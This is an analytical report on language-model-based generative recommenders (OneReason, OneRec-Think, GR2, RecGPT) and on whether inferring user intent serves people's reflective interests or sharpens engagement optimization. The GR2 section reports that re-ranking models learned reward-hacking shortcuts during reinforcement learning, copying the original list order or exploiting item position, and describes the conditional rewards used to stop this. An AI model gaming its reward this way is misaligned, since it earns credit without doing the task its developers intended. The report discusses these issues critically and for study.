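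The paper presents this reward as suited to cases where a user may have several valid choices, but it accounts for them only loosely because it compares every recommendation with the one item the user chose. Another pair of shoes might serve Lena equally well, but it would get credit only for the tokens its code shares with that of the pair she bought.

Evo-Rec, a later academic system, also judges reasoning against the item the user chose, but with a finer measure. According to *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), it bases the reward for a chain of thought on the whole ranking that follows from it, and the reward is higher when the chosen item appears nearer the top.

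### OpenOneRec and the diagnosis behind OneReason

Kuaishou released its next reasoning model, OpenOneRec, in versions with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, along with large datasets and a benchmark, RecIF-Bench. Its training likewise combined text alignment, fine-tuning on several tasks and reinforcement learning for recommendation. As with OneRec-Think, the team saw no significant advantage from thinking mode.

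The *OneReason Technical Report* looks for an explanation in research on image-processing models. Such a model can miscount the fruit in a picture because it detects an apple that isn't there. It can also detect everything correctly but count an eaten core as a whole apple. The report calls the corresponding abilities in recommendation *perception*, which means identifying what an item code stands for, and *cognition*, which means organizing a user's history into coherent interests. OneReason divides cognition into three further levels, and its benchmark tests each level separately.

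| Level | What the model must do | Benchmark tasks | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, perception | Understand an item's code | Describe an item, find the code for a description, answer questions about an item | A good rating from another language model, the right code, or the right option |
| R1, derivation | Connect one item to another | Choose a related item from a list | The option marked as related |
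| R2, evolution | Follow an interest over time | Select the actions that belong to an interest, or write out how it developed | Agreement with a reference set of actions or a reference account |
| R3, recommendation | Combine the other abilities | Generate the next videos, products, adverts or live streams | Items the user went on to engage with |

To develop perception, OneReason trains on 578 billion tokens, including general text that preserves its other abilities, before it is trained in recommendation reasoning. It learns what individual code tokens mean, then what pairs of tokens mean, then how whole codes correspond to descriptions. Other exercises explain the links between items, such as a video that led to a search and then to a product. Finally, the model trains on user timelines in which captions randomly replace some of the codes.

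Three tokens can't carry much detail, so the team also removes detail from the descriptions. They replace exact prices with price bands, drop model numbers, and shorten "pink top with a brown skirt" to "top with a skirt". Otherwise, the model would learn to invent details that the code doesn't contain. But this also means the model can't reason about some of the details that matter to a buyer. OneReason could learn from a code that Lena looked at running shoes of a certain brand, but probably not that she kept choosing the wide fitting.

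A model can also infer the wrong intent because it misreads an item. In a test with a small model, one version read the code for a romance about an arranged marriage as a medical drama and made up a title for it. If the model relied on this description in its chain of thought, it could wrongly infer that the viewer is interested in medicine.

For derivation, OneReason trains on about 400,000 pairs of items, each with an explanation of the link. One published example pairs a video about flooring materials, which gives prices per square metre, with a video about furnishings. The explanation is that a viewer working out the cost of floors will probably soon be budgeting for bedding and rugs. A language model removes pairs whose only link is something like a shared audience.

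The 130,000 evolution examples cover longer periods. One language model picks out the moments when an interest begins, narrows or ends, and another checks whether the order of events matters, whether the history supports each step, and whether the account avoids "mind-reading". That last check is hard to reconcile with inferring a hidden intent. In practice, the examples have to stay close to what the user visibly did, which makes them more reliable but limits how much they can include about motives.

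### How OneReason builds a chain of thought

The team describes recommendation reasoning as abductive, meaning that it goes from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. A history like Lena's supports several next items at once, whereas a maths problem usually has one answer and each step should follow from the last. The model therefore has to use its chain of thought to propose *interest points*, hypotheses such as "preparing for a long race", and compare them.

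A larger language model writes the example chains from which OneReason learns. This teacher receives a user's profile, her timeline and the item she engaged with next. It works in three steps, which the *OneReason Technical Report* summarizes as

*C* = Abstract(*P*, *H*)

*Z* = Expand(*C*, *H*)

*z*\* = the *z* in *Z* with the highest *s*(*z* | *C*, *H*, *d*)

*P* is the profile, *H* the history and *d* the type of item to recommend. *C* is a compressed description of the user, *Z* is a set of interest points, and *z*\* is the one selected at the end of the chain. The score *s* is only conceptual, and the teacher compares the alternatives in prose instead of calculating it.

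*Persona abstraction* produces *C*. It might describe Lena as a recreational runner who cooks at home and likes bargains. The description is supposed to guide the later steps without determining their results, and it can allow for more than one person. In one of the report's examples, an account's activity includes children's cartoons in the morning, cooking videos before dinner and sport late at night. The teacher infers that a family shares the phone and tries to identify the current user. If the runner were actually Lena's husband, this step would be the most likely to detect it.

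*Interest expansion* then lists a few interest points with the evidence for each. Lena's might be race preparation, home cooking and discount shopping. The team limits the list to about five because longer lists filled up with weak possibilities.

In *transition inference*, the teacher compares the interest points and chooses a direction. Repeated actions, searches and dense recent activity count for more, while routine restocking and one-off actions count for less. These rules would probably discard a single tap on a blender, but they would give more weight to Lena's midnight browsing because it is frequent and recent. However, they can't distinguish a habit she values from one she would like to break.

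The teacher is given the answer, as in earlier systems, but may not name the next item or use details that only that item would reveal. The team then assesses the chains for factual accuracy, sound logic, useful detail, leaks of the answer, and consistency with the item the user chose. A chain that correctly identified Lena's race but pointed to shoes would do badly on consistency if she next tapped a blender. The team says it prefers "causal-style" explanations only as a way to build good training data, and doesn't claim to identify the causes of anyone's behaviour.

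Before the reasoning chain enters the training data, software replaces each reference to a past item with that item's code, so OneReason can identify the exact video or product that supports an inference.

### A student and a new game

One case in the *OneReason Technical Report* describes a male student aged 18 to 23. He mostly watches live streams of shooting games, but also watches phone reviews and buys snacks. He once clicked an advert for *Delta Force*, a recently released shooting game.

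OneReason's chain of thought begins with the creators he follows, 69.57% of whom make gaming content. It concludes that games are his main interest and that phones and snacks come behind. It then proposes three interest points:

- New ways to play, or new equipment, in tactical shooting games. The evidence is a comment he left on a video about the game *PUBG* and his click on the *Delta Force* advert.
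- News and comparisons of iQOO phones. He liked a test of one phone's frame rate and clicked several phone adverts.
- Reviews and offers for nostalgic snacks, which he has clicked on repeatedly.

In its chain of thought, the model ranks the first higher. It infers that his enthusiasm has spread from *Peace Elite*, the game he watches most, to others of the same type, and that *Delta Force* fits because it is a popular new release. It ranks phones second because no recent launch would cause a burst of interest. After the chain of thought, the model generates the code of a video. The correct answer was a video about equipment in *Delta Force*.

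An earlier version of the model, from before reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning that followed, predicted more *Peace Elite* from the same history. The later version does better by reasoning about a type of game instead of one title. A list of what he had watched most probably would not have led to *Delta Force*, so this example shows what an inferred interest can add.

But the chain includes almost nothing about why he watches these games. He may want to improve, follow the streamers or avoid his coursework. Its reason for not recommending more snacks is that, after a few clicks, similar products would have a lower *conversion rate*, the share of recommendations that lead to a purchase or another action the platform wants. This gives the platform a reason to stop showing him snacks whether or not he wants any.

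### What the rewards count as correct

Imitating a teacher can't take the model far beyond the teacher's ability, so OneReason continues with reinforcement learning. It trains separately on video, products, adverts and live streams, because training on all four together gave conflicting signals and weakened thinking mode.

Each run uses GRPO. To save computation, the model writes *N* chains of thought for a user and generates *K* items from each, which gives *N* × *K* attempts for the price of *N* chains. The reward for an item is

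*R* = *R*(hit) × *R*(diversity)

*R*(hit) is 1 if the user went on to engage with that exact item, and 0 otherwise. *R*(diversity) belongs to the whole chain of thought:

*R*(diversity) = (*m* − 1) / (*K* − 1)

where *m* is the number of different first tokens among the *K* codes. The first token roughly indicates an item's category.

Suppose *K* is 8, and a chain of thought concludes that Lena needs running shoes. If the model then generates eight pairs that all start with the same token, *m* is 1 and the reward is zero, even if she bought one of them. If the eight items start with four different tokens, the reward for a correct pair is 3/7, or about 0.43. If all eight first tokens differ, it is 1. Rewarding variety suits a system that has to supply varied candidates, but it works against what the model learned from its teacher, which was to commit to one direction. A chain of thought that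 leaves several possibilities open can earn a higher reward than one that identifies precisely what Lena needs.

Two adjustments keep the training stable. The method lets reasoning tokens change more in each update than item tokens, because even small changes to item tokens can quickly narrow the range of recommendations. It also gives less weight to misses, which would otherwise outweigh the few hits.

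The team tried two ways of combining the four specialist models into one. In *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, each specialist generates chains of thought and items. The team keeps the attempts that produced an item the user later engaged with and removes those with poor or inconsistent chains. It then uses the rest to train a single model that has already had some reinforcement learning on mixed data.

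The other method, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, lets the combined model make its own attempts. The specialist for that type of item then assesses each token:

signal = log P(token | specialist) − log P(token | combined model)

The signal raises the token's probability when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. The method focuses on attempts where the two models disagree most. Here the specialist's probabilities define what is correct, but the specialist learned them from hits.

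In both cases, success is ultimately measured by engagement. Unlike OneRec-Think's reward, rejection sampling does remove some bad reasoning.

### Reasoning without text

Written reasoning is slow, and many generative recommenders use latent reasoning instead, as RecGPT-V3 does in its experts. ReaRec, an early example, repeatedly feeds its internal vectors back into the model to refine its representation of the user. LatentR³ trains latent reasoning with reinforcement learning and needs no written chains, according to *Reasoning While Recommending* (2026), which applies latent reasoning to reranking. *S²GR* (Guo and Liu, 2026) describes a Kuaishou model that inserts a "thinking token" before each token of an item's code. Training pulls each thinking token towards the group of codes that contains the right answer, so the thinking token is a rough guess that the next token refines.

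Other designs shorten the process further. CARE, the system in *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026), draws more deeply on the user's history for every token it generates, without the delay of extra reasoning steps. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses latent steps to refine the scores of items already under consideration. S²GR explicitly treats the code of an item the user chose as the right answer, so a thinking token for Lena would stand for a region of the catalogue. That token might help the model find shoes even if it didn't represent a race.

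### GR2: reasoning about a short list

Meta's GR2 reasons at the end of the cascade. After other models retrieve and rank the items, GR2 receives the remaining short list, writes a chain of thought, and reorders the list. It can therefore compare items directly. If Lena's list contains two pairs of shoes and a running belt, the model could reason that putting one pair and the belt near the top would be more useful than putting both pairs there.

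In *Generative Reasoning Re-ranker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a re-ranking model in stages that resemble Kuaishou's. The model learns the item codes, then learns to imitate filtered chains of thought from a larger model, and is finally trained with reinforcement learning. During the last stage, it learned the shortcut of leaving the list in its original order. The earlier ranking is presumably already good, so copying it reliably earns a fair reward without using the reasoning.

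*Generative Reasoning Re-ranker (GR2)*, a reader's notes on a paper by Liang and colleagues, describes their use of conditional rewards. The model could earn a bonus for correctly formatted output while copying the list in its original order, so it now receives the bonus only when it moves the item the user chose towards the top.

In the June 2026 *GR2 Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues found a related shortcut, in which the model exploited an item's position in the list. They also found that imitation training collapsed at industrial scale, and replaced it with a form of on-policy distillation. They compressed the model's input to spread out the computation needed for training, and distilled its reasoning to reduce the response delay. In *Diffusion-GR2*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) also try to reduce this delay, by changing how the reranker generates text.

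### What runs in live systems

Kuaishou tested OneRec-Think live in its main video app on 1.29% of traffic. Before the user opens the app, the full model writes the chain of thought and generates the opening tokens of an item's code, for example the first two. When the user opens the app, an ordinary OneRec model with up-to-date information adds the last token. If the first two tokens lead to running shoes, OneRec can choose among running shoes based on what Lena is doing now, but it can't switch to a blender. Kuaishou updates the reasoning model daily on about 20 billion tokens of new data.

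The evidence for live use of GR2 is weaker, because the abstract of its technical report describes results on industrial-scale traffic but doesn't mention a release to users. *TGR* (2026), another industrial report, describes a more ambitious design in which one layer improves the existing ranking stages and a second layer for generation and reasoning replaces the cascade entirely.

Kuaishou has deployed OneReason for local-services advertising, a narrower setting than the one OneRec-Think ran in. OneReason's original training did not include this area, so the team first trained it further on it. A ten-day live test covered part of this business, with 5% of traffic each in the treatment and control groups.

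Kuaishou's deployment has a slow route and a fast route. On the slow route, Kuaishou gathers user data every day or every hour, and OneReason predicts each user's next items offline and stores them in a database. On the fast route, OneRec generates candidates when the user opens the app. A ranking model then scores the stored predictions and the new candidates together. If no stored predictions are available, the system uses OneRec alone.

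This makes the live OneReason more like RecGPT than their designs suggest. On the slow route, OneReason, like RecGPT, supplies candidates, and another model decides which of them appear, although the *OneReason Technical Report* criticizes RecGPT for modelling intent without making the whole recommendation decision. OneReason is trained daily on what people did that day, so it adapts quickly to both new interests and new impulses.

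The deployment chapter describes OneReason turning user data into item codes, but doesn't specify whether it writes a chain of thought before making the stored predictions. Elsewhere, the report suggests saving thinking mode for harder cases, where the extra time is worthwhile. It also notes that training on chains of thought can improve recommendations even when the model doesn't write them out, so the live system could benefit from that training either way.

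On the fast route, the system converts OneReason's most relevant predictions into vectors and passes them to OneRec through an extra input called a "Thinking Token". Despite the name, this token carries information about the predicted items, not the text of OneReason's reasoning. OneReason doesn't choose the items on this route.

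## The case that inferring intent serves what people want on reflection

Suppose Lena, who is training for a marathon, clicks on three discounted kitchen gadgets in one week. A recommender that learns from clicks will show her more of them the next week. She can only click on what she sees, so her new clicks will include even more kitchen gadgets and give few signs of any other interest. Alibaba's *RecGPT Technical Report* argues that systems trained this way overfit to a narrow part of the past, miss interests that are new or haven't yet shown up in behaviour, and steer more attention to products that are already popular. A system that reasons about Lena's motives could suggest a foam roller for her training, even if neither she nor similar shoppers have ever clicked on one.

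This is a good argument that inferring intent can bring variety. But a system could look beyond Lena's past clicks and still fill her screen with things she would rather not see. To show that inferring intent serves what people want on reflection, we also need reasons to think that clicks misrepresent what people want and that a model of their motives would do better. Economists and computer scientists have provided much of that reasoning in work that isn't about any particular recommender.

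### A user with two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the bowl of chips, also turn the idea into a mathematical model that treats a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. The user views items one after another. When an item appeals to system 1, she automatically moves on to the next. System 2 can decide to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

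Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to view an item.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the user gets nothing more out of the session, but system 1 keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of those costs her *W*. This gives

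expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, system 2 stops her from opening the app in the first place.

Suppose each item in the flash sale is worth 3 to Lena, her time is worth 1 per item, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. She looks at five items and gains 10. The shop then tests two changes. One brings in products that hold her considered interest for longer, and the other brings in products that are harder to scroll away from.

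| Version of the sale | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Value to Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer considered interest | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More temptation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |

The shop sees nine items in both tests, so it can't tell from its session data that one change nearly doubled the value to Lena while the other cut it by 40%. If the shop keeps adding temptation, her sessions grow to 15 items, at which point she gains nothing from them, and any further increase makes her stop visiting. The shop would see her engagement rise steadily and then see her leave, without knowing why. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the version that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

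None of this depends on bad motives. An independent browser plug-in that reordered the page on Lena's behalf would go wrong in the same way if it could learn only from her behaviour.

Engagement is sometimes a good guide. If no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximizing engagement is nearly optimal for the user. Adding temptation can even help at first if the tempting items are also better. When the version that maximizes engagement differs from the best one for the user, it is either more moreish or holds system 2's interest for longer with less valuable items. A long series of instructional videos does the latter if one short video would have been enough. Online shops have a similar problem. If Lena can't find suitable running shoes, she may view forty pairs, and her long session will look like enthusiasm.

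### From predicting behaviour to inferring a mental state

The two-system model shows why a platform would want to know more about its users than how they behave. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues, 2023) extends the point to any algorithm that learns from human behaviour. An *inversion problem* arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure. The paper compares this to sonar, where a submarine's commander wants to know how far away an object is, but the instruments record only how long a sound takes to return. To convert time into distance, the crew needs a physical model of how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, and more echoes wouldn't replace that model. Similarly, more clicks help a platform predict clicks, but it needs some psychology to infer what people want. *Human bias in algorithm design*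 (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that even accurate algorithms misread preferences when psychological biases affect people's choices, so the trouble isn't technological.

The best evidence in *The Inversion Problem* comes from an audit of Facebook. The audit found that in the United States, Facebook's main feed ranked Black friends' posts below white friends' posts for white users, and the reverse for Black users. It found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. Yet when asked which posts they would like to see, users valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show this bias. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase it. The feed had probably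 learned a bias that users showed when scrolling quickly but didn't endorse. This evidence is more persuasive than the analogy with chips because the researchers compared what people did with what they said they wanted.

The article also gives some independent support to Alibaba's complaint that recommendations are too narrow. People tend to explore less than would be good for them, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. A recommender could exactly match the mix of Lena's past purchases and still offer her too little that is new.

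Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, state the underlying assumption as an equation:

ε = *D* − *D*\*

*D* is the choice a person makes, *D*\* is the choice she would make if she had carefully considered all the information available at the time, and ε is her error. They call *D*\* her "reflective equilibrium", a term adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. It is close to what this report means by reflective interests, and it allows people to differ. Conventional recommenders, they argue, implicitly assume that ε averages out to zero after accounting for the features of the person and the choice. That would be reasonable if Lena's errors were random. But if she consistently buys too much after midnight, her errors won't average out, and a system that learns from her choices will learn to repeat those errors.

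According to *The Inversion Problem*, no methods existed in 2023 for fitting psychological models to individual users at scale. The strongest argument for inferring intent is that language models can now fill part of this gap. They have learned from a vast amount of writing in which people explain their purchases, regret them, put things off and plan for races. A model that infers Lena may be putting off sleep can also draw on what people have written about whether they were glad to be shown a sale at such times.

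### Inverse Theory of Mind

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, built a system to test a version of this idea. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, use a language model to reason backwards from a shopper's actions to the beliefs that would explain them. Their system has five stages:

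1. It turns each recorded action into a plain sentence, such as a note that the user selected a certain colour.
2. It reconstructs what else the user could have chosen on that page and sorts the options into close alternatives, secondary ones and irrelevant ones.
3. It proposes several beliefs that could explain each action, and then several that could explain the whole session.
4. It removes near-duplicates and keeps up to 50 varied beliefs. In the study, the number of candidates per user ranged from 337 to 3,167.
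5. It writes seven different personas, each of which could explain all the evidence, and combines their predictions.

Reconstructing the options a shopper chose from is an improvement on just listing her clicks. In one example, a shopper picks a vanilla air freshener with a decorative tassel from among eight variants. Her choice is better evidence of her taste than it would be if the page had offered only one.

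The final stage deals directly with the possibility that several explanations fit. For a trait such as extraversion, the combined estimate is

estimate = (Σ *w*ₕ*s*ₕ + α*m*) / (Σ *w*ₕ + α)

where *s*ₕ is the score that persona *h* implies, *w*ₕ is the weight of that persona, *m* is the average in the general population, and α is the weight of that average. When the evidence is weak, α rises and the system falls back on the average instead of committing itself to a story.

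Chen and colleagues tested the system on records of Amazon shopping sessions from 46 people who had also completed personality and attitude questionnaires. Personality predictions from the combined personas differed from people's own scores by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.84 when everyone was given the population average and 0.95 when the language model relied on a single persona. Chen and colleagues attribute the single persona's larger error to stereotyping, such as taking every careful shopper for an anxious introvert. The combined method's correlation with the real scores averaged only 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.26, so it may not distinguish one person from another at all. Some of its advantage probably comes from making predictions closer to the average.

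It did better on shopping attitudes, such as whether people do research before buying. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.6%, compared with about 72% for methods that use one persona. Their scoring gives partial credit for near misses, and the average miss was still almost a point out of five.

They also tested whether the personas help predict behaviour. For 27 people, the system used 70% of each person's sessions to predict the product categories in the rest. For each person, at least one of its top three categories was right. But naming the most popular categories achieved this for 24 of the 27. On a measure that balances missed categories against wrong ones, the system tied with ordinary step-by-step prompting. It was somewhat better at putting the right categories near the top.

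A language model predicted a user's exact next action correctly 25.7% of the time with the inferred persona, 17.1% with a persona based on interviews and questionnaires, and 19.1% with no persona. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that their system understands people better than an interview does, because its personas describe specific episodes, which suit this task. The personas may also have included information about the actions they helped to predict. Chen and colleagues describe setting sessions aside for the category test but not for this one, and the 15 users in this test supplied 90 sessions, or six each, which is close to the average of 6.3 from which the system builds a persona.

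None of the four tests asked shoppers whether they endorsed a recommendation. The results suggest that a language model can extract some information about shoppers' general attitudes from their browsing, for about $79 per person in this unoptimized form. They do not show whether the inferred beliefs were the shoppers' real reasons.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues come closer to testing that in *Behavior Latticing* (2026). They start from the inversion argument and build a personal assistant that combines observations from different days and applications into hypotheses about the user's motives. If a student keeps asking a chatbot to do her homework, the system might connect this with her overfull calendar and her interest in research, and protect some time for study instead of just finishing the assignment. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters judged its hypotheses deeper than those of an existing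 method (1.17 versus −0.37) but, if anything, slightly less accurate (1.30 versus 1.72).

In a second study, 12 people let the assistant observe their computer use for at least four days and then rated actions it proposed. They rated actions based on inferred motives as better at meeting their underlying needs and about as useful in the short term. This evidence is modest but relevant, since the users themselves judged the actions. However, a shop has much less information about a user than an assistant that sees everything on the screen.

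### One history, several intents

Chen and colleagues call the step from browsing to personality "under-determined", and the same is true of the step from behaviour to intent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theoretical paper on attributing goals and beliefs, describes a closely related task in machine learning as famously underspecified. That task is to infer what an agent is trying to maximize from what it does.

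Lena clicks on several pairs of running shoes at midnight. Suppose there are only two explanations: she needs shoes, or she is bored. Before seeing the clicks, the system gives each a probability of 50%. Bayes' rule says how to update them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | need) / P(evidence | boredom)

If bored people click on shoes as often as people who need them, the fraction on the right is 1 and the probabilities stay at 50%. A hundred more such clicks would still leave the probabilities at 50%, however well the system could predict those clicks.

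Now Lena types "cushioned marathon shoes" into the search box. Suppose somebody who needs shoes would do this with a probability of 0.4, and somebody who is bored with a probability of 0.1. Then

P(need | search) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.25 = 80%

The search is informative because people make it much more often for one reason than for the other. But the 80% depends on numbers that the shop doesn't have. If the probability that a bored person makes the same search is 0.3, the result is only 57%. If most midnight visitors are bored, so that the probability of need starts at 20%, the original search raises it to 50%. To estimate these numbers properly, the shop would need data from visits where it already knew who was bored. A language model can supply plausible guesses, but the personality results above show how wrong they can be.

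The calculation also assumes that the list of explanations is complete. Suppose the 50% for need is split into 25% for Lena's own marathon and 25% for her husband's. After the search, boredom falls to 20%, and the two marathons rise to 40% each. The system is more confident that somebody needs shoes but has learned nothing about who will wear them. Real lists are far longer. *MindZero* (2026), a paper on inferring people's goals and beliefs from their actions, notes that the exact calculation can become intractable in real domains because there are infinitely many possible hypotheses and estimating how likely each action is under each one takes a lot of computation.

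Defenders of inferred intent reasonably reply that the inference doesn't have to be perfect. *The Inversion Problem* proposes something like an uncertainty interval for mental states. A pantry that restocks fruit automatically but allows for several explanations for an empty bag of Doritos does better than one that treats all eating alike. A shop that assigns equal odds to need and boredom could show Lena the shoes without the countdown clock. Search engines have already benefited from a partial inversion. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on high-ranking results partly because of their position, and engineers improved the rankings by correcting for this, even though they knew little else about what searchers were thinking.

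### From the motive to endorsement

Even if the system correctly infers that Lena needs running shoes, she may not want a countdown offer on them, perhaps because she knows that she buys the wrong size when a clock is running. The same kind of arithmetic makes the gap visible. Suppose that Lena would on reflection welcome a countdown offer in half of the cases where she needs shoes, and in a tenth of the cases where she is bored. With need at 80%, the probability that she would welcome the offer is

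0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

Even if the system became completely certain of her need, the figure would rise only to 50%. The remaining uncertainty is about what she thinks of this way of meeting that need, and she might answer differently about the same shoes without the clock.

Knowing that Lena is bored isn't enough to tell what she wants on reflection either. In the two-system model, system 2 can enjoy the first five items of a flash sale and regret only the next four. Automatic choices are also often good, and *The Inversion Problem* notes that they can be better than deliberate ones in familiar, predictable situations. A recommender that assumed Lena always wanted protection from her impulses would still be relying on a crude theory of her.

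### Evidence beyond clicks

The natural response to both problems is to collect better evidence. Platforms already have some from searches and purchases, and they could ask users for more.

Lena chooses her own search words, so they reveal a good deal about what she is looking for, but much less about why, or for whom. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out that people also often change their behaviour according to their best guess about how a system works. If Lena has learned that one search for shoes fills her home page with shoes for a fortnight, she may look for them elsewhere. The shop could then mistake her caution for a lack of interest.

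Purchases cost money and usually take several steps, so they tend to be more deliberate than clicks. *The Inversion Problem* suggests comparing behaviours that differ in this way. If late-night shoppers click on blenders as often as on running shoes but buy far fewer of them, the blenders may be attracting automatic clicks, though they may also just be too expensive. Giving more weight to deliberate behaviour, as RecGPT's interest model does, reduces the bias from automatic behaviour but doesn't remove it. Inferring what people would choose after full consideration requires a psychological model of how the bias shrinks as they deliberate more.

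A return shows that something went wrong after the purchase. If the customer gives a reason, such as "too narrow", it can show whether the product fit poorly or the customer changed their mind. But keeping a product is weak evidence of endorsement, because sending back a cheap blender may not be worth the trouble, and Lena can't return energy gels she has eaten. Returns also don't account for the hour she spent browsing.

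Patterns in visits can help to identify moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how many people come back as well as how long they stay, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign. They also suggest adding breaks. If many people leave at a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. A platform can use these tests to learn about a type of content or a group of users, but rarely to learn what a particular user was trying to do.

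Surveys can measure endorsement more directly. In the two-system model, suppose people say they wanted to view five items, but the log shows nine. The four extra items imply that *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4, so *p* is 0.8, and the shop can distinguish the last two rows of the table above. Reducing regret to zero would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never opens the app has none. Surveys are also expensive, so a platform has to apply a few people's answers to many others like them. *The Inversion Problem* gives a hypothetical example in which 50-year-olds regret their Doritos while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't. That rule would be useful for stocking a pantry, but it would be wrong about some 50-year-olds. Timing also matters, because Lena may answer differently at one in the morning than at breakfast.

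Stated goals come closest to what a user wants on reflection, because she names what she wants the system to serve. They can also correct a false inference, particularly if she can edit her profile. But Zhao and colleagues point out that people often struggle to put their needs into words even when asked, and give this as one reason to infer motives. Stated goals also tend to be general. If Lena says she wants to spend less, it isn't obvious whether the shop should hide the half-price running shoes or put them at the top.

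Ludwig and colleagues propose testing which choices reflect careful thought by giving a small random sample of a platform's users additional information and suggestions before they choose. Choices that already reflect careful thought should change less than others. If a reminder of their recent spending leads many midnight shoppers to drop a blender but almost none to drop running shoes, blender purchases at that hour are a poorer guide to what people want than shoe purchases. The test doesn't require a theory of why people buy blenders at midnight, but it isn't conclusive, since some people will ignore the reminder and a persuasive suggestion could lead others to abandon a choice they had considered carefully. After such a test, inferred intent could help predict which other purchases people would reconsider.

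## The case that inferred intent strengthens engagement optimization

Taobao could use a correct inference about Lena's marathon to help her or to take advantage of her. The outcome depends on the objective engineers train the language model on and on the ranker that chooses which of the model's suggestions she sees.

### A better user model with the same purpose

Lazar and colleagues divide a recommender's work into three tasks: representing the items, modelling the user's preferences and values, and selecting and ordering items to serve them. They write that in practice, platforms order items by a proprietary "value function", typically a weighted sum like the social media formula given earlier. A language model can greatly improve user modelling without changing the value function, in which case the platform knows more about Lena but uses that knowledge for the same purpose as before.

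In *Lecture II* (2024), on how platforms distribute attention, Lazar says a language-model agent that finds content for people need not optimize for engagement, "though of course it could". He thinks the existing platforms are the most likely to act on the idea. RecGPT and OneReason come from companies that already run large feeds, though they are not independent agents of this kind.

According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural signals in high-volume settings disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. A language model could also personalize the temptation in the two-system model. A click model might learn that late-night shoppers like discounts, while a language model might infer that Lena responds to discounts on things that promise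 to make her more organized.

Theoretical work supports the claim that optimizing for engagement can harm users, but not that it always does. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models people who repeatedly choose between the best item in a recommended set and doing something else. The system can learn their preferences from these choices, yet optimizing for engagement signals can still leave them significantly worse off. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, trained recommenders in a toy society to test user retention as a reward. Those that maximized engagement generally, but not always, led to worse outcomes than those aligned with users' interests.

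Inferred intent could also be valuable to advertisers. In an article from the University of Cambridge, Chaudhary and Penn warn of an "intention economy", in which companies would use language models to profile how people's attention and communication style relate to the choices they make. Chaudhary expects lasting intentions to be especially profitable for advertisers to target. Lena's marathon, for example, will influence her spending for months. He and Penn treat this economy as an aspiration so far, so their warning is about where incentives could lead.

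### How RecGPT's training signal moved towards clicks

Alibaba's publications on RecGPT show how an engagement objective enters a system that began with a different one. V1's interest model learned from curated examples that reviewers had checked against a standard for genuine interests, although its tag model also learned from clicks and purchases.

In V2, the experts that write item tags learned from what users did next. After supervised training on those later interactions, the experts went through reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy:

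*R*(acc) = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ 1[*c* is in *f*(*T*)]

*C* is the set of product categories the user went on to interact with, and |*C*| is its size. *T* is the expert's list of tags, and *f* converts the tags into categories. The sum runs over every category *c* in *C*, and the bracket is 1 if the tags cover that category and 0 if they don't. The reward is therefore the share of categories in *C* that the expert's tags cover.

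Alibaba also wanted tags that meet human standards, differ from one another and have a suitable length. When it simply added the four scores together, easier objectives such as diversity came to dominate the training, and accuracy fell from a hit rate of 29.2% with supervised training alone to 27.4%.

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* describes the solution, *constrained reward shaping*, which turns the other three scores into conditions:

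*R*(V2) = *R*(acc) × 1[*R*(align) ≥ τ₁] × 1[*R*(div) ≥ τ₂] × 1[*R*(len) ≥ τ₃]

*R*(align) is a model's estimate of how well the tags meet human standards, *R*(div) measures how much they differ, and *R*(len) scores their length. τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are minimum scores that Alibaba sets in advance. Each bracket is 1 if the list reaches the minimum and 0 otherwise, so missing any minimum makes the reward zero. The hit rate rose to 32.6%.

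Constrained reward shaping solves an engineering problem, but it gives behaviour priority over alignment. If the alignment threshold τ₁ is 0.7, a list with an alignment score of 0.71 gets as much reward as one with 0.95. Above the threshold, only better prediction of behaviour increases the reward.

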